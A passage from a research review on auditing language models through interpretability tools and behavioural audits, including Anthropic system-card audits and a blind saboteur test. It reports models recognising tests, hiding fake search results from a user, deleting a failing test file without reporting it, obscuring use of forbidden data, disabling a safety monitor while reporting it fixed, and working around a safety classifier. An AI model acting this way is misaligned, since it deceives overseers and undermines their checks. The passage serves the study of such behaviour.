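Agents that write their own prompts also missed the assumption in this model. They instead found shorter and plainer answers, code without formatting, and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. Their developers argue that the model organism is at fault because its side effects are more noticeable than its intended behaviour. A commenter on *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* pointed out that the training examples were themselves short, plain paragraphs. The commenter suggested training the model on its own answers, written under an instruction that the user is female, so that its style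 would change less. Another commenter had tried such agents on AuditBench models and also found side effects, such as a Qwen model often answering questions about the Chinese Communist Party that it would normally refuse.

The model organism is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning outside the laboratory also has side effects. Each run also ends once the agent has confirmed one difference, so many runs will probably stop at the most obvious one.

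Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by meaning and look for differences within each group. A language model writes one hypothesis per group from about 20 pairs of answers, and they test it on other prompts from the same group, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false positives. In their main test, they instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though they left out the prompts written about it. They had chosen personas that show clearly in ordinary answers, so the result is little evidence that the method would find an assumption that rarely appears. They did not compare their method with an SAE.

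Prompts cannot reveal a difference that never affects the text. The SAE in Kempf and colleagues' comparison had the same limit, because it was attached to Llama and read Gemma's answers as text. Its failure is therefore not evidence about how an SAE attached to Gemma would perform. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

There is some evidence for this from the people who built the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ran an SAE on the activations of models trained to assume either a male or a female user. They ranked the features by

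score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d)

where d is how often the feature is active in general, so that features active on almost everything rank low. A small auditing model guessed the user's gender more accurately with this information than from the answer alone. The same information from the original Gemma did not help. The researchers had also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data during training, to avoid the unusually readable traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

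However, the auditor was told that the model had a belief about the user's gender, so it only had to choose between male and female. Even with this hint, SAE features worked less well than prefilling and user persona sampling, which had success rates above 90% without access to activations. The experiment shows that the activations contained information about the user's gender, but an auditor without the hint would have had to pick out the gender features from all the other active ones.

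## Audits of production models and a test of what the tools add

Most of the models in the earlier cases had flaws that researchers had planted. When a company audits a model before release, nobody knows what flaws it has, if any, so auditors can't check their findings against a list of known flaws.

### Which features grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading model to examine its internals. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). They checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots. Then they measured how much each feature's average activity had risen between an early snapshot and the final model on each of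 several sets of text.

Some of these sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it emails it could use for blackmail. Features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that had grown most on these sets. The table gives their ranks, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
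|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The obvious interpretation is that the model had become more inclined to treat the scenarios as artificial. The researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts of the honeypots, which are invented situations with an opportunity to do something wrong, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated the features. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary web documents.

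The concern was already known from transcripts, in which the model said more and more often as training went on that it was being tested. Anthropic gives this and the feature comparison as its two reasons for concentrating on the subject. Knowing about the remarks probably also made it easier to pick out the features from top-ten lists that also included features for colons in data files, word fragments and sexual roleplay. The sexual roleplay feature ranked first on financial crimes. People had also replaced the automatic names of the four features in the table with their own.

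A method that doesn't use a dictionary gave similar evidence. The researchers used the same formula as in adversarial decoding to exaggerate the differences between the new model's predictions and those of Claude Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model pointed out more often that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, sometimes offering "a reality check" to a user who had a fact wrong.

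### Suppressing the features

The researchers wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and whether recognising them made it behave better. Counting its remarks could not show either, so they steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four in the table. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

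On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. Suppressing each of ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour in what amounts to 1,000 responses, so damage from steering alone probably doesn't explain the increase. For comparison, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering.

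The effect was a few percent in the research sabotage scenario and zero in the financial crimes scenario. In longer conversations run by an auditing agent, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" had one of the clearest effects. In one conversation, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Mostly, though, the steered model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

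This is good evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but it did not depend on the SAE. The direction from the "fictional" and "real" sentences also increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and anyone who already suspected test awareness could have written those sentences. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot, the SAE features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

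The audit led Anthropic to change the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. It removed training environments and data that it suspected of encouraging test awareness, and judged this partly effective. The UK AI Security Institute found that a preview of the new model mentioned being tested in 12.7% of its scenarios without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the new model was slightly better at telling tests from real use. The change may therefore have reduced how often the model mentioned tests more than it reduced the model's ability to recognise them.

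### From ranking features to watching for them

In its November 2025 audit of Opus 4.5, Anthropic again compared snapshots of the model, using an SAE with about three million features. A feature for narrative prose had become more active on three sets of tempting scenarios, which might mean that the model increasingly represented them as stories. Anthropic says the significance of such trends is unclear.

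An auditing agent that read and wrote only text produced a more important finding. It gave an early snapshot of the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The snapshot left these out of its answer and told the user that interpretability research was progressing well. The researchers then looked at the SAE features and found that one for ignoring prompt injections (text planted to hijack a model) and one for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active. This suggested that training against prompt injections had taught the model to omit suspicious material without saying so, and that the model represented the omission as a kind of concealment. The researchers monitored these features during training and found the same pattern in other transcripts.

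User persona sampling and third-person sampling led to a similar explanation, and the sampled text often described the search results as fake. Twelve of 30 third-person samples suggested that the answer might be uncooperative or deceptive. The SAE's clearest added benefit was a way to look for more cases.

One observation in this audit did start with a feature. A feature for fraud and deception was often active when the model was asked to play a human, even for harmless customer-service practice. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning, since training a model to play such roles might strengthen its representations of deception. A more mundane possibility is that the feature partly represents pretending to be someone else, since many of the passages that activate it most involve someone assuming a false identity.

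By February 2026, SAE features were one of several audit tools. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output. The card still has a section on comparing models' internals, but in a case of unexpected replies in Russian, text descriptions of activations gave the more specific clue.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a different use of the SAE, which was to select training transcripts for review. Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and found features that matched them. It then added features noticed in earlier investigations. During training, it flagged any transcript on which one of these features was more active than on 99% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting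 groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying of those that remained.

The filtering is necessary because a 99% threshold flags about 1% of transcripts for every feature even when nothing is wrong. With 100,000 transcripts similar to the reference set, that is about 1,000 false alarms per feature. The method still found real episodes. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active as the model searched a computer for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so.

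These episodes were new to the researchers, but they had chosen most of the concepts beforehand. They were using the SAE more as a detector, a role in which SAEs had done worse than linear probes at Google DeepMind.

Open-ended comparison was also less useful for explaining what training had changed in Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and that how much a feature had grown was not clearly linked to what it did when steered. For example, strengthening a feature for unsafe code could make the model refuse a task it had been doing unsafely. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for key phrases or commands found examples that had reinforced the behaviour. Searching the data had also been one of the best tools in the Haiku audit.

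### What the descriptions caught and the features missed

Anthropic also used an NLA's verbalizer on Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The model never wrote about grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, and some of these described worry about being penalised for the deletion.

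The SAE had a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect the SAE was too small to learn one. The instructions said that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so a reader could have guessed that the model was thinking about its score. The researchers did not test whether these thoughts affected the model's behavior.

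In another case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer to its task. It used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying SAE features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the query was an accident. That may be right, but the SAE had no feature for grader awareness, so it could lack other relevant features too.

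Anthropic also switched to the verbalizer to measure test awareness. It applied the verbalizer at the start of the model's turns in automated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Anthropic found signs of awareness, stated or unstated, in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. It found unstated awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal use of its coding tool. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The researchers suppressed awareness with directions from contrasting prompts, without using SAE features, and again saw a moderate rise in misbehaviour, mainly in cooperation with misuse.

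Later audits also covered test awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Internal analysis fills about 30 pages of the Mythos Preview card but only about four pages of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it appears in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

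### A blind test with three saboteurs

The system cards cannot show how often an audit misses something. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual behavioural audit on models with faults that their builders knew about but the auditor did not.

The researchers made five models from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Three were trained to sabotage the company, and two were benign. To create the training examples, the researchers told a model to sabotage real internal tasks and let it plan in private, then removed the instructions and the plan. One of the three sabotage models was trained on examples of extreme sabotage and the other two on subtler examples. One of those two was also trained on synthetic documents about its behaviour. None of the models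 was trained to hide from an audit.

The auditing agent Petri, which also appeared in AuditBench, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97% and the chance for each benign model below 50%.

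The evidence in the audit described by Treutlein and colleagues came from transcripts. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It disabled the monitor by making the functions that supply warning patterns return empty lists, then reported the problem as fixed. In another, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit used text throughout, and neither SAE features nor any other reading of activations contributed to the findings.

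On its own, the agent exposed only the extreme saboteur. It noticed the other two in individual transcripts and almost always recorded this in its summaries, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. Average scores did not help, because even the benign models behaved oddly more often than ordinary Sonnet 4.5. Bowman caught the two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was particularly useful. It covers a broad category, so sorting by it is a form of open-ended search that requires no guess about sabotage.

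The test provides little evidence about careful saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to detect a model that does only slightly worse work, in ways that look like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises an audit. The experiment did not include these cases, where access to a model's internals might be most useful.

### Predicting what an edit will do

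An audit that turns up a strange behaviour still has to explain it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help with this on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the target model to each of many prompts.
2. A language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
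3. An agent investigates the cause with 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model made an error in code for generating random numbers. The explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers do not treat such explanations as established, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers for their test.

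The test gives another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit. The agent must estimate the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. Some agents can also make five calls to a tool (an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle) that reads the target's activations. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models.

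None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predicting agent and a range of tool settings. Karvonen and colleagues also tried, by hand and automatically, to get the agents to use the tools better, without success. It is therefore less likely that one weak agent or a badly chosen setting caused the failure, as had been a concern with the SAE on AuditBench.

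The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a random integer "between min and max", which pointed the agent to the parameter names. But in other cases the output lacked the relevant information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the outputs, which almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Suppose a prompt mentions a lighthouse and the model writes a story about a lonely sailor. An SAE might show features for lighthouses and loneliness, but the agent can already see both in the text. It needs to know whether the sailor would still be lonely if the prompt mentioned a bakery instead, and the activations on the original prompt do not directly show that.

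The tools in this test could only read activations, whereas the causal evidence in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from suppressing features and observing what the model did. CHIVE therefore does not show whether an agent that could steer with SAE features would predict edits better.

### What a model did and what it believed

Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, call their test a proxy for the company's use of similar tools in its system cards. Anyone able to run the model could get the right answers by making the edits, whereas auditors mostly use interpretability when no such check is available. The behaviours tested were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing, which would give the tools more to find. Even so, the researchers do not find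 it encouraging that the tools failed on behaviours with simple causes.

They also reply that auditors often want to know what a model believed. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then left a place where the user could add the setting later. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, although neither was mentioned in the text, while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles these results by suggesting that the model represented its action as getting around a check but did not consider this wrong.

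Such a finding can be valuable in itself. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a claim that the model thought its workaround was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. That is a prediction about a changed situation, and the tools did not improve predictions of that kind. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with someone reading only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

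### Judging an explanation and proposing one

The agents in CHIVE's test received a behaviour and a possible cause, and had to judge whether the two were connected. They did not have to come up with the cause themselves. A tool could be poor at testing explanations and still be good at suggesting them, so the negative result does not refute the argument for using the tools for discovery, though it weakens the case for relying on feature names to decide which of several explanations is right.

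CHIVE's own discoveries came from a language model that read 30 responses to the same prompt, so it could notice recurring behaviour. The system completed thousands of investigations. This open-ended search uses no SAE, but by design it finds only behaviour that shows up in text. Karvonen and colleagues did not compare this language model with one that also had SAE features.

Their data would allow a more direct test of whether SAE features help an agent discover the causes of a behaviour. One agent could propose causes for each behaviour from the transcript alone, and another from the transcript and the SAE features, with both allowed to try the same number of edits. If the second agent found more edits that changed the behaviour, the features would have supplied useful hypotheses, whether or not they also helped anyone judge those hypotheses.
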